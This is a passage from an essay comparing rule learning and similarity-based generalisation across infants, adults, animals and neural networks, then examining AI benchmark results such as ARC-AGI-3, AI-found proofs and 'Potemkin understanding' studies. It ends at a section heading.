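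The failed replications do not prove that infants can't learn such rules. An infant may learn a pattern but find both kinds of sentence equally uninteresting, so its behavior would not show what it had learned. McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*, warn that methods in infant research have limitations that larger samples cannot remove. Still, citing the 1999 study as proof that humans extract algebraic rules in their first year means relying on results from 48 infants that studies of several hundred failed to replicate.

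### Training on one range and testing on another

With adults, psychologists can run hundreds of trials and choose which cases each person sees. One method is to train people on part of a range and test them on the rest. In a 1997 study by Edward DeLosh, Jerome Busemeyer and Mark McDaniel, people learned how one quantity depended on another from examples in the middle of a scale, then made predictions for values beyond the examples at both ends. They extended a straight-line relation quite accurately, but their predictions for curved relations drifted from the curve. A learner who only recalled the answer to the nearest example would instead have given the same answer for every value past the last example.

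The researchers explained this with a model that recalls the nearest examples and continues the slope between them. An estimate for 10 seconds could be made the same way from a table of falls, by extending the straight line between the nearest entries. So people went beyond the examples, but may have done so without learning the formula.

Categories allow a sharper comparison. The most influential theory of categorising by similarity is the generalised context model, which Robert Nosofsky published in 1986. It assumes that people store every example, or exemplar, with its label. The probability of putting a new item x in category A is its total similarity to the stored members of A, divided by its total similarity to all stored items:

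P(A | x) = Σ s(x, a) / Σ s(x, e)

Here a runs over the stored members of A and e over all the stored items. Similarity falls off exponentially with distance, s(x, e) = exp(−c × d(x, e)), where c sets how quickly. For items with two features, such as the width and tilt of a set of stripes, a common version of the distance is

d(x, e) = w₁|x₁ − e₁| + w₂|x₂ − e₂|

The weights w₁ and w₂ say how much attention the person gives to each feature.

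Michael Casale, Jessica Roeder and Gregory Ashby used striped discs of this kind in 2012. Some participants learned categories with a rule that is easy to put into words, such as "wide stripes go in A". For others, the boundary between the categories ran diagonally, so the right answer depended on a combination of width and tilt that people find hard to describe. They then showed both groups discs with new combinations of width and tilt, for which the old boundary still gave the right answers. People who had learned the easily described rule applied it to the new discs almost perfectly. The others showed no sign of transfer, although they had learned to sort the original discs.

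This does not cleanly separate rules from similarity, because a model that only compares items with stored examples can also transfer perfectly. If a person attends only to width, w₂ is zero, so the distance between a disc with a new tilt and a stored disc of the same width is also zero. The model contains no statement of the rule, although ignoring tilt achieves much of what the rule would.

#### Rules with exceptions

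In 1998, Michael Erickson and John Kruschke added exceptions to a rule so that an exemplar model could no longer account for people's answers by setting one feature's weight to zero. Their participants sorted rectangles that varied in height and in the position of a short line inside. Height determined the category of nearly all the rectangles, but a few had the opposite label. People had to attend to both features to get these exceptions right.

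The researchers then tested rectangles outside the training range, including some whose closest trained neighbour was an exception. People judging by similarity should tend to give those rectangles the exception's label. Instead, the participants mostly followed the rule, but still classified the exceptions correctly. They seem to have learned a rule and memorised some cases, much as a learner of English knows that the past tense ends in "-ed" and also knows "went".

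In 2007 Paulo Rodrigues and Jaap Murre proposed a modified exemplar model that fit these results better. A year later, Stephen Denton, Kruschke and Erickson reported a new experiment whose results the modified model failed to fit, while a model combining rules and exemplars did better. This is good evidence against the exemplar models proposed so far, but it can't rule out every future one, because a theorist can always change the measure of similarity after seeing the data.

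### Animals and the simpler explanation

Pigeons do not seem to favour rules that people can state. When J. David Smith and colleagues trained pigeons on both kinds of striped-disc category in 2011, the birds learned them equally fast, whereas people find the kind with a statable rule much easier. Macaques are more like people. In a 2015 study by Smith and colleagues, macaques and people both applied a one-feature rule to untrained regions with little loss, and did worse with the diagonal kind.

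Pigeons can learn even complicated categories by association. Brandon Turner and Edward Wasserman reported in 2023 that pigeons learned several such categories of lines and rings, improving from about 55% correct to 95% on easier ones and to 68% on the hardest. A simple model that strengthened associations after correct choices and weakened them after errors learned in much the same way. An animal's ability to sort complicated categories is therefore poor evidence that it has learned a rule.

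Relational matching is meant to be harder to pass by association. The animal sees a sample pair, such as two identical circles, and must choose between a pair of identical squares and a pair of different shapes. Neither choice shares a shape with the sample, so the animal apparently has to match by the relation "same" or "different". Roger Thompson, David Oden and Sarah Boysen found in 1997 that chimpanzees could do this if they had earlier learned to use tokens for "same" and "different". In 2015 Anna Smirnova and colleagues reported that two hooded crows could do it after being trained only to match identical items.

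Yet a simpler explanation could be that the animal responds to how varied a display looks. One measure of variety is entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of the display that each kind of item takes up. Sixteen identical icons have an entropy of 0 bits and sixteen different ones have 4 bits. Michael Young and Wasserman found in the 1990s that pigeons trained on such displays gave in-between responses to mixed displays, as if they were judging degrees of variety. The birds also tended to treat two different icons as "same", a mistake that a person who had learned what "different" means would not make. The mistake makes sense if the birds responded to entropy, because two different icons have only 1 bit, which is closer to 0 than to 4.

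Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli argued in 2008 that an animal could also pass relational matching by picking the pair whose variety is closest to the sample's. Two identical items always have 0 bits of variety and two different items always have 1, so this strategy gives the same answers as a rule about same and different. More trials with pairs therefore cannot show which strategy the animal is using.

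Martin Giurfa and colleagues reported in 2001 that honeybees trained to choose whichever colour matched one they had just seen could then do the same with smells. No surface feature connects a colour to a smell, so this seems to require the idea of sameness. But in 2018 Alex Cope and colleagues simulated a small network, based on the insect brain, in which neurons respond less to something the bee has just encountered. A bee could learn to approach whatever produces the weaker response, which works for both colours and smells and doesn't require the bee to compare two things.

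Researchers who study animals often cite a maxim of the psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan, who wrote in 1894 that one should not explain behaviour by a higher faculty if a lower one will do. But experimenters can control only for the lower explanations they have thought of, and it is unclear how low some of those are. The entropy of a display, for example, does not depend on which icons are in it, so an animal that responds to entropy has learned an abstract principle that applies to cases with different surface features, though a cruder principle than "same".

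### The same tests on neural networks

It is easier to check what a learner has seen when the learner is a neural network, and several researchers have borrowed the psychologists' designs. In 2022 Ishita Dasgupta, Erin Grant and Thomas Griffiths published a test that leaves one combination of features out of the training examples. Suppose a network is trained on red circles labelled "dax" and on blue circles and blue squares labelled "wug", then tested on a red square. Colour alone accounts for all the training labels, so the simplest rule labels the red square "dax".

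An exemplar model gives a different answer. Suppose each mismatched feature multiplies similarity by 0.2. The red square then has a similarity of 0.2 to both the red circle and the blue square, and 0.04 to the blue circle, which matches it in neither feature. With one stored example of each kind, the probability of "dax" is 0.2/0.44, or about 45%. Standard networks generalised more like the exemplar model. The researchers also measured separately whether a network found colours or shapes easier to learn, because such a preference can look like a rule.

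An answer of "wug" still doesn't prove that the learner judged by similarity, because the rule "red and round means dax" also fits the three training cases. A learner that favors longer rules would call the red square a wug without comparing it to anything.

Stephanie Chan and colleagues gave this test to transformers in the same year, comparing what the models learned from examples in the prompt with what they had learned in their weights during training. Small transformers trained on artificial data generalised mostly by similarity when they learned from the prompt, but they applied what was in their weights more like a rule. In models trained on ordinary language, learning from the prompt was considerably more rule-like, especially in larger models. The researchers suspected that this was because many regularities in language depend on only a few features. Small transformers trained on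 artificial data with that property also became more rule-like. So the same architecture can generalise either way, depending on its training data.

Andrew Lampinen and colleagues followed this up in 2025 with invented facts about things with nonsense names. A model that reads that femps are more dangerous than glons should be able to infer that glons are less dangerous than femps. Models generally made such inferences more flexibly when the facts were in the prompt than after further training on the same facts. Anyone who concludes that a model uses rules or exemplars therefore needs to specify how it learned the material.

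#### Putting known parts together

Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that human thought is systematic, meaning that anyone who can understand "dogs chase cats" can understand "cats chase dogs". They held that symbolic systems explain this because such systems build thoughts from parts by rules, and that the neural networks of the time did not explain it.

Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested a newer network against people in 2023. Participants saw 14 examples from an invented language in which some words stood for coloured circles and others for operations, such as repeating a colour three times. They then translated new combinations of these words. People gave the answer that the rules required about 81% of the time. The network, a small transformer trained on many similar invented languages, did so about 82% of the time. It also made some of the same mistakes as people, such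 as translating words one by one in the order they appeared.

This result answered the claim that networks can't be systematic, but it has two weaknesses as evidence about how people think. The network's training examples deliberately included the kinds of mistakes people make, which partly explains why its errors resembled theirs. The network also still did poorly on kinds of novelty that its training had not covered, including longer outputs.

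Griffiths and colleagues, who include Lake, conclude from this and similar work that neural networks now do three things about as well as people, by the standards researchers apply to people: combining known parts, producing new structures and learning quickly from a few examples. Researchers used to treat all three as signs of symbolic rules. For example, about 67% of the sentences produced by GPT-2, a language model from 2019, had a grammatical structure that appeared nowhere in its training data.

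They acknowledge that a misspelling or a change of tone can still alter a model's behaviour in unexpected ways. People are not fully systematic either. Both people and language models judge arguments less accurately when the conclusion conflicts with what they know about the world.

Psychologists used to infer that people have mental symbols because they thought nothing else could produce certain behaviours. That inference fails if even one neural network produces the behaviour without symbols. People may nevertheless use symbolic rules, and the networks may have developed something equivalent. Griffiths and colleagues still think that symbolic systems describe the problems that minds solve. They note that all the successful networks trained on material that symbolic systems had generated, such as language, mathematics and computer code.

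This argument weakens the conclusions people drew from the transfer experiments more than it weakens the experiments themselves. If someone applies a rule to discs unlike any they have trained on, comparison by overall resemblance still can't explain it, whether the rule is held in symbols or in weights. But the experiments can't show which form the learner uses. Marcus and his critics spent years debating that form with data that could only show whether the learner was relying on resemblance.

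If a language model behaves like a participant in a famous experiment on categories, it may be reproducing results from its training text, which isn't a concern with pigeons. An experimenter can reduce this risk by inventing new categories, but the training text may still describe how people usually respond to that kind of task. In *When can an AI agent serve as a model of human psychopathology?*, Schulz and Scheuber (2026) examined 43 studies that describe machines in psychiatric terms such as "anxious" or induce similar states in them. Similarly, none of these studies ruled out that the model was reproducing what its training text says about people in that condition.

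### Errors and response times

Pylyshyn proposed a way to tell apart processes that produce the same behaviour. As Alhama and Zuidema explain, he distinguished rules that merely describe what a system does from rules that the system encodes. Newton's law describes a planet's orbit, for example, but nothing in the planet encodes the law. In *Computation and Cognition* (1984), he called two systems weakly equivalent if they give the same outputs for the same inputs, and strongly equivalent if they also go through the same steps. He argued that psychologists can find evidence of strong equivalence in how response times and errors change from one problem to the next.

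Suppose one clerk adds numbers column by column and another looks up each sum in a complete table. They give the same answers, but if the numbers have twice as many digits, the first clerk takes about twice as long, while the second still needs only one lookup. Errors can also distinguish methods. Someone who ignores distant carries makes mistakes only on sums where a carry passes through many columns, while someone who uses the school method carelessly may slip in any column. Both might score 99%, so an examiner has to look at which sums they got wrong to tell the methods apart.

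In 1991, Scott Allen and Lee Brooks gave people a simple, perfectly reliable rule for sorting drawings of imaginary animals and let them practise. They then showed them new animals, some of which closely resembled a practice animal from the other category. People were slower to classify these and made more mistakes, even though the rule they had been given still gave the right answer. The resemblance would not have affected people who used only the rule, and people who used only resemblance would have got most of these animals wrong, so people evidently used both.

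Response times can also be ambiguous, because they can rule out many procedures and still leave more than one. In 1966 Saul Sternberg asked people to memorise a few digits and then say whether a further digit was among them. Each extra digit in the list added about 38 milliseconds, which suggested that people check the list one item at a time. James Townsend later showed that a process which checks all the items at once, but more slowly when there are more of them, can produce the same steady increase.

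A second test can sometimes separate processes that produce the same response in the first. Schulz and Scheuber describe an experiment in which Andreas Olsson and Elizabeth Phelps taught people to fear a face. Some received a shock after seeing it, some watched another person receive one, and some were only told that a shock would follow. All three groups reacted alike to the visible face. When the face appeared too briefly to be seen consciously, the people who had only been told about the shock no longer reacted.

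Griffiths and colleagues want comparisons between people and networks to include error patterns, response times, uncertainty and what the learner can put into words, as well as accuracy. Response time is a poor measure of difficulty for language models, because a standard transformer does nearly the same amount of computation for each word it produces, however hard the problem.

Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026), in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, discuss two substitutes for response time in models. One is surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model assigns to a word, which researchers often compare with how long people take to read it. The other is the length of the reasoning that many recent models write before they answer. Neither corresponds directly to human response time. Larger models don't necessarily predict reading times better, and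 a model's answer may be fixed before it writes the reasoning that supposedly led there. Shah and colleagues also warn that a model can match human results closely on average and still fail on the few conditions designed to distinguish between theories.

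## What do AI systems' successes on unfamiliar problems show?

An experimenter who suspects that a language model has seen a test before can invent a new one. François Chollet's ARC benchmarks do this on a large scale. Every puzzle has its own rule, so remembering the answer to one should not help with the next. During 2026, the best AI models went from near-zero to near-perfect scores on the newest of these benchmarks.

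### A grid puzzle

The first two versions, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, use the kind of coloured-grid puzzle that CompressARC tackled. The grids have up to 30 rows and 30 columns. Models usually receive them as numbers, with each number from 0 to 9 standing for a colour. A very small puzzle of this kind might use grids with a single row:

3 3 1 7 7 → 1

2 5 8 → 5

4 4 6 9 9 → ?

The answer is 6, because the rule is to return the colour in the middle.

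Real puzzles are harder, but people solve an average ARC-AGI-1 puzzle in about 30 seconds. Computers did poorly on them for years. The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% by brute-force search through combinations of hand-written operations. By November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 had reached 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. These scores are hard to interpret because developers may have trained their models on huge numbers of similar puzzles.

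### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 removes the worked examples too. It consists of 135 simple video games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of squares and can press one of a few keys or click on a square, but gets no explanation of what the keys do or what counts as winning. A model learns little more from its prompt than that it is playing a game and should try to win.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, had its own studio design the games. Later levels combine what earlier ones introduced, so a player who gets through the first level by luck usually needs a better idea of the rules to continue. The designers avoided letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". As a practical check, they considered two games too alike if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate programs put together. Chaitin's measure of complexity works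 the same way, since two games that share a rule can share part of a program.

The foundation published 25 of the games and kept the other 110 private. It made the private ones harder and different in kind, so that practice on the public games would help less.

A model's score depends on how few actions it needs. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the model takes a actions, then

level score = (h / a)²

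with a cap on the extra credit for beating the baseline. On a level with a baseline of 10 actions, a model that takes 20 gets 25% and one that takes 50 gets 4%. Testers stop a model that goes much beyond that. Only moves in the game count, so a model can think for as long as it likes before each one. The score therefore measures how much experience of a game the player needed, which is close to what Chollet means by intelligence.

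#### The human baseline

The foundation set the baseline by paying members of the public in San Francisco to play games they had never seen. About ten people tried each game, once each. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the baseline for a level was originally the number of actions the second-best player took. This gave luck too much weight, because in at least one level a player who guessed wrong at the start could no longer match the lowest count.

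The foundation therefore switched to the median player among those who completed the level. It also raised the cap on a level's score from 100% to 115%, because a player who easily beat the baseline on every level but one could still score below 100% overall. Together the two changes raised scores by about half a percentage point.

The foundation's claim that people can solve all the games means that at least two people finished each one. On the 25 public games, 145 of the 342 recorded attempts, or about 42%, reached the end. All ten people who tried one game finished it, but only two of the 14 who tried another did. The median for a late level includes only players who were good enough to reach it, so the baseline is harder to beat than it sounds.

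### From under 1% to 100%

The foundation tested four leading models in March 2026, and all of them scored below 1%. The best results then rose quickly:

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | standard harness |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | standard harness |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | standard harness, high reasoning effort |
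| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | standard harness, maximum reasoning effort |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | reasoning kept between steps, high reasoning effort |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100% | probably reasoning kept between steps |

Opus 5 might have done better with more effort, since ARC Prize had time to test only one setting (*Claude Opus 5*, 2026). GPT-6.2's 100% probably came from the same kind of test as the higher of Astra's two scores, because the results list gives the GPT-6 models 99.95%, which matches that score. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 also scored above 97% in November, so the success does not depend on one company's methods.

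#### What the harness contributes

A harness is the software that connects a model to a task. It gives the model each new picture, sends the model's chosen action back to the task, and controls what the model can remember. The standard harness for ARC-AGI-3 discards the model's private reasoning after every action and keeps only the reply, where the model can leave notes for itself.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) argued that the benchmark's test harness made its models look worse than they were. The harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after each step, so the model had to work out the game afresh every time. It also dropped the oldest part of the history once it exceeded 175,000 characters, which is enough for at most 42 pictures of 4,096 squares each. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old history instead of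 dropping it, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. By OpenAI's estimate, the average human tester scored 48%.

OpenAI had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but the foundation's own tests of Astra supported it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results with the standard harness and with one that used OpenAI's memory features. With those features, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to "none".

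Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that many reports, including her own outlet's, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. On the same harness as Sol, Astra scored 62.7%. Constantin is right about the comparison, but her headline goes too far, because the harness that produced the 99.9% contained no strategies and no information about the games. It let the model keep its own conclusions, as people do when they remember why they made their last move. The standard harness is fairer for comparing models, but the 99.9% is the better figure to compare with people.

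Some harnesses do contribute much more. The foundation describes one that researchers at Duke University built after working on a few of the public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. If OpenAI's memory features had worked like that, they would not have brought Astra close to 100% across private games.

The foundation warned in April that a developer could prepare a model by training it on many artificial games in the style of ARC-AGI-3. Such practice might teach useful habits, such as trying each key once at the start, but not the rules of a private game that worked differently from all the practice games. OpenAI's Astra would still have had to discover those rules by playing.

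At its maximum setting and with its reasoning kept, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. This efficiency rules out blind trial and error, which had been the best approach only a year earlier. The program that won a preview competition in 2025, with a score of 12.58%, worked largely by predicting which actions would change the picture. The foundation found that leading models mostly play about as efficiently as people once they have worked out how a game works, although it had expected AI to need many more actions than people even after learning to finish the games.

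### How the models played

A model can win a level of a game with a mistaken theory of its rules. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 recordings of two models from earlier in 2026, which both scored below 0.5%. In one game, Claude Opus 4.7 won the first level in 37 actions on the mistaken assumption that a click teleported its character. The game was about pushing objects and matching shapes, but the first level was easy enough that the mistake didn't matter. On the second level, the model kept clicking on targets to "fill" them and never recovered.

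Many of the other failures were plain pattern matching. The models mistook unfamiliar games for Tetris, Frogger or Breakout because part of the screen looked similar, and then wasted actions testing those games' rules.

Astra's recordings look very different. In a game with a rotating hub and coloured parts that change length, it invented a shorthand for the state of the game and for its plans. One plan was "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 stand for colours. When testers also let it run its own code, it wrote small programs for each game. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find a route, then added rules for combat and later for moving patrols. It wrote another program to check its predictions against what happened.

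The shorthand leaves out nearly everything in a picture of 4,096 squares and keeps the few quantities that the rules of the game act on. A player who compared each picture with earlier ones would have little use for a variable such as the length of part 8. So the notes are better evidence of abstraction than the score, and they fit Wilkenfeld's account of understanding as a compact representation that generates useful information. But a model's notes may not record everything that determines its moves. The shorthand also seems to come from the standard harness, where the model has to write down anything it will need later. The highest scores come when OpenAI's system preserves the reasoning instead, and outsiders can't read that reasoning.

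#### Reactions to the result

*Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (Bauschard, 2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "Welcome to the AGI era" at Astra's launch. The foundation defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. It called Astra a step change and meaningful progress towards generalisation, but said it was not claiming Astra was AGI. When it launched the benchmark, it had said that a perfect score would not prove AGI. The games have a narrow format, fixed goals and rules that involve no chance, unlike much of what people deal with. Chollet, who designed the benchmark, was impressed enough to bring forward his forecast for AGI, saying that progress had been twice as fast as he predicted (*GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI*, Pixel Magazine, 2026).

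Gary Marcus, whose experiments with infants started the dispute over algebraic rules, has long argued that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he calls it "extraordinarily vindicating" that Astra builds such models. He thinks the key question is how robust this ability is, and complains that outsiders know little about how the system works. Other AI systems have since achieved near-perfect scores, which shows that the ability is not unique to Astra. These scores are weaker evidence about robustness in Marcus's sense, because they come from the same set of games.

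### Right answers from unintended rules

Melanie Mitchell's group at the Santa Fe Institute has tested more directly whether models find the rules that puzzle designers intended. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) used ConceptARC, a set of 480 grid puzzles built around 16 simple ideas such as "inside and outside" or "same and different". They asked three models for both the answer and the rule behind it, then compared the models' rules with the intended ones. They also had people's answers and rules for the same puzzles from an earlier study.

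When OpenAI's o3 received the grids as numbers and could run code, it got 75.6% of the answers right, compared with 73% for people. But about 27% of its correct answers came with a rule that was unintended or wrong. That share was about the same for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, about 19% for Claude Sonnet 4 and about 7% for people.

One of the puzzles had the same intended rule as the small example above, to return the middle colour. Claude's rule was to find the numbers that appear least often, sort them and return the second smallest, or the only one if there was just one. This also works in the example. In 3 3 1 7 7 and 4 4 6 9 9, only the middle number appears once. In 2 5 8, every number appears once, and the second smallest is 5. But if the row were 5 2 8, the middle colour would be 2 and Claude's rule would give 5. Someone looking at coloured squares would be unlikely to think of this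 rule, because it depends on numbers that the designers assigned to the colours arbitrarily. Grey (5) does not come between red (2) and light blue (8) in any visible order.

Claude's shortcut was a rule that covers rows it has never seen, though not the rule the designers intended. This is not pattern matching as defined here, because Claude did not compare the new row with stored ones. The case resembles Goodman's grue, where the examples fit two rules and the learner's prior decides between them. The 27% is therefore how often o3's stated rule missed the intended one, not how often o3 answered by comparing rows with stored ones.

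A model might also produce a rule that it did not use. In over 90% of the cases the researchers checked, the answer matched the rule, whether or not the answer was correct. The rules are therefore reasonable evidence of how a model reached its answer, though it could have reached the answer another way and then fitted a rule to it. The rules also varied between runs. When the researchers ran a sample of puzzles three times, a model's rule fell into the same category all three times in only about 55% of cases.

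The comparison with people has weaknesses too. For about 19% of people's correct answers, the rule they gave was missing or too unclear to classify. People also saw pictures while the models saw numbers, and people given numbers might use similar shortcuts. Beger and colleagues accept that nobody has tested this. They reply that others had taken high scores on the same number grids as proof of humanlike abstraction, and that their own results undermine that inference even if people would use shortcuts too.

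Scores can also make models look worse than they are. When o3 received the puzzles as images, it produced the correct grid for 29.2% of them but stated the intended rule for 40%. It often found the rule and then failed to draw the grid correctly.

#### Have newer models improved?

Two studies from late 2026 follow up this work, but neither repeats the comparison of stated rules with intended ones. In the first, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, tested whether models can use a rule in several ways once they have found it. For the middle-colour puzzle, a model would have to:

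- write a program that returns the middle colour of any row
- judge which of five new pairs follow the rule
- make up a new pair that follows it
- correct a faulty pair, such as 4 4 6 9 9 → 9
- work backwards from the answer 6 to a row that would produce it

The researchers used the public training puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, which the models had very likely seen. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 solved between 84% and 89% of them in the ordinary way. These three models and two others each passed all five tests on only 21% to 58% of the puzzles, a drop of 25 to 52 percentage points.

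Some of this drop is simple arithmetic, since a solver with an independent 90% chance of passing each test would pass all five only 59% of the time. Models also often contradicted their own rule after writing a correct program for it, which is more revealing. Their success was also unstable. GPT-5.4 passed all five tests on 185 of 400 puzzles in one run and 188 in another, but only 146 puzzles were in both groups. So it passed 81 puzzles in only one of the two runs, which would be odd if it simply had the rule or lacked it.

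On 50 new puzzles, the models passed all five tests only 1% to 8% of the time. Beger and colleagues did not measure how often people would pass. They kept a new puzzle as long as at least one colleague other than its author could solve it in the ordinary way.

The second study, *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026), used a program to generate 1,600 new puzzles based on the same 16 ideas. Each puzzle had three examples and ten test grids, instead of the usual one to three test grids. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5% of the test grids right. It solved at least one grid in 93.2% of the puzzles, but all ten in only 23.2%.

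If the model had either found a puzzle's whole rule or got nothing right, it would have solved all ten grids for 63.5% of the puzzles and none for the rest. If it had an independent 63.5% chance on every grid, it would have solved all ten for only about 1% of the puzzles. The actual share lies between the two. Some of the model's successes therefore seem to come from complete rules, and many others from partial rules that cover only some of the cases. Testing only one grid per puzzle would not have revealed this difference.

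Mondorf and colleagues trained a much smaller network from scratch on these puzzles, and it did far better with more examples. With three examples of each puzzle, it solved all ten test grids in 2% of the puzzles. With 24 examples, it did so in 58.3%, more than any of the language models, which had only three. A learner that ends up with a partial rule may have had too few examples to rule out the alternatives.

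Mondorf and colleagues tested only models with public weights, which were weaker than the best models of the time. The models in the PotARCin study also predate GPT-6. So the finding about unintended rules describes models from 2025. A model that plays the games as efficiently as Astra might well do better on all these tests.

### New proofs

When an AI system solves an open mathematical problem, the solution can't have been in its training data, because nobody had written one. OpenAI says in its July article that GPT-5.6 Sol, which could hardly play the games in the standard harness, had solved longstanding problems such as the cycle double cover conjecture.

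This conjecture is about networks of points joined by lines. According to the conjecture, if a network stays in one piece when any one line is removed, there is always a set of closed loops that together use each line exactly twice. The outlines of a cube's six faces are such a set for its edges, since each edge borders two faces. The same idea works for any such network that can be drawn flat without its lines crossing. The conjecture is difficult to prove for the other networks because they have no faces to use.

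A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also found with AI, followed in November 2026. The hypothesis is that certain points where the zeta function equals zero all lie on a single line. The positions of these zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Mathematicians had already checked trillions of them without finding an exception, but for the reason Leibniz gave, that could not prove the rule.

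A related pattern shows how badly such checks can mislead. A standard formula estimates that there are about 78,628 primes below a million, but there are actually 78,498. The estimate is also too high for every larger number anyone has checked. Yet John Littlewood proved in 1914 that it is sometimes too low, so someone who extended the pattern from the known cases would be wrong. The first known exception is a number with more than 300 digits.

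A proof has to cover all the cases at once, so a correct one expresses something general no matter how its author found it. But its correctness doesn't show how a system arrived at it. Suppose a proof takes 100 steps, with ten plausible options at each. Choosing at random would succeed once in 10¹⁰⁰ attempts, which is more than any computer could make. If reading many other proofs had taught a system to choose correctly 90% of the time, about one attempt in 38,000 would succeed, and a program that checks proofs could reject the rest. Real proofs don't come with neat lists of options, but the calculation shows how much a good sense of what usually comes next can achieve when mistakes are easy to detect.

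Two steps in different branches of mathematics may have nothing in common on the surface. To apply an argument about whole numbers to geometric shapes, such a system has to recognise a relation that holds in both. Recognising that relation is abstraction as defined here, even if the system finds it by comparing cases. A sceptic's claim that the system only matches its position to similar positions in known proofs is more plausible for proofs that closely follow earlier ones.

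The vast training data matter more for the claim about learning from few examples. A model trained on much of the mathematical literature starts with many of the ideas needed for a new proof. In Chollet's terms, its priors are very large, so even a famous proof may be weaker evidence of efficient learning than winning an unfamiliar game in 50 moves. But generations of mathematicians knew much of the same literature and did not find the proof, so combining those ideas must have been a large part of the work.

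Mathematics also suits AI systems for reasons that do not apply to every field. The foundation argued in April that models reason well in fields where their training covers the necessary knowledge and where answers can be checked exactly, and it regarded this as a limit that people do not have. Mathematics meets both conditions. The games meet the second, since a player can tell when a level is won, but they were meant to require almost no specialised knowledge. Astra's success with them therefore counts against the foundation's claim about knowledge.

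An examiner could use Leibniz's test of exceptions to check whether a system understood its own proof of, say, the Riemann hypothesis. In 1936 Harold Davenport and Hans Heilbronn described a function that has the same kind of symmetry as the zeta function but, unlike it, can't be written as a product with one factor for each prime. Their function has zeros off the critical line, so any proof of the Riemann hypothesis must contain at least one step that fails for it. A system that understood why its proof worked should be able to find such a step and explain why it fails.

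## What do AI systems' inconsistent failures show?

Researchers also look for failures that fit badly with a system's successes. A model might explain a rule correctly and then break it, or solve a problem and then fail when someone changes the numbers. From such a failure people often argue as follows:

1. If the system had grasped the principle, it would have got this case right.
2. It got the case wrong.
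3. So it had not grasped the principle, and its right answers elsewhere came from pattern matching.

The first step assumes that nothing else, such as a slip or a limit on answer length, caused the failure. The last step assumes that pattern matching is the only alternative to the principle, but the unintended rules that models gave for ConceptARC puzzles were neither. How much a failure proves depends on how well the experiment excludes these possibilities. Most of the best-known experiments tested models from 2024 and 2025, so their error rates describe only those models.

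### Defining a concept and using it

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, looked for models that could define a concept but not use it. The name refers to Potemkin villages, façades with nothing behind them. For example, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. It then completed an ABAB poem with a word that didn't rhyme and, when asked about the word, answered correctly that it didn't rhyme.

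Their argument begins with exams. A few questions can show that a person understands a concept because people misunderstand concepts in only a few ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables, instead of five, seven and five, will get every haiku wrong in the same way. Let an interpretation f mark each possible use of a concept as valid or invalid, let f\* be the correct interpretation, and let F be the set of interpretations that people actually have. A smallest set of questions S is a "keystone" if

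f is in F, and f agrees with f\* on all of S ⟹ f = f\*

A machine may interpret the examples in a way people would not consider, so it can answer every test question correctly and still be wrong on others. This resembles Kripke's puzzle about "quus", a function that matches addition on every sum a person has done so far but differs on some other sums. The difference here is that people's prior assumptions rule out such strange alternatives, while a machine's may not.

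The researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. On concepts they had defined correctly, they still failed about 40% of the tasks that involved producing an example or editing one. They also gave wrong answers to about 27% of yes-or-no questions about whether something was an example. (The paper reports this last figure as 0.55, because it doubles the error rate so that pure guessing scores 1.)

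A model with one consistent misconception would give answers that were wrong but consistent with each other. To test for this consistency, the researchers had models produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then judge in a separate query whether it was an example. In 2025, GPT-4o's answers conflicted about 32% of the time, but o3-mini's did so only 1.5% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 2%.

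The researchers listed mistakes they thought nobody who understood the concept would make, but did not give the same tasks to people. Their assumption is convincing for rhymes, but less so for deciding whether a Reddit post shows a psychological bias, where the right answers came from experts' opinions. People can also fail to apply definitions they know. In 1989 Shlomo Vinner and Tommy Dreyfus reported that many students who could give the textbook definition of a mathematical function did not use it when deciding whether particular examples were functions.

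Newer models have been similarly inconsistent. In the PotARCin study, models from early 2026 often contradicted a grid rule after writing a correct program for it.

### Good predictions from a bad map

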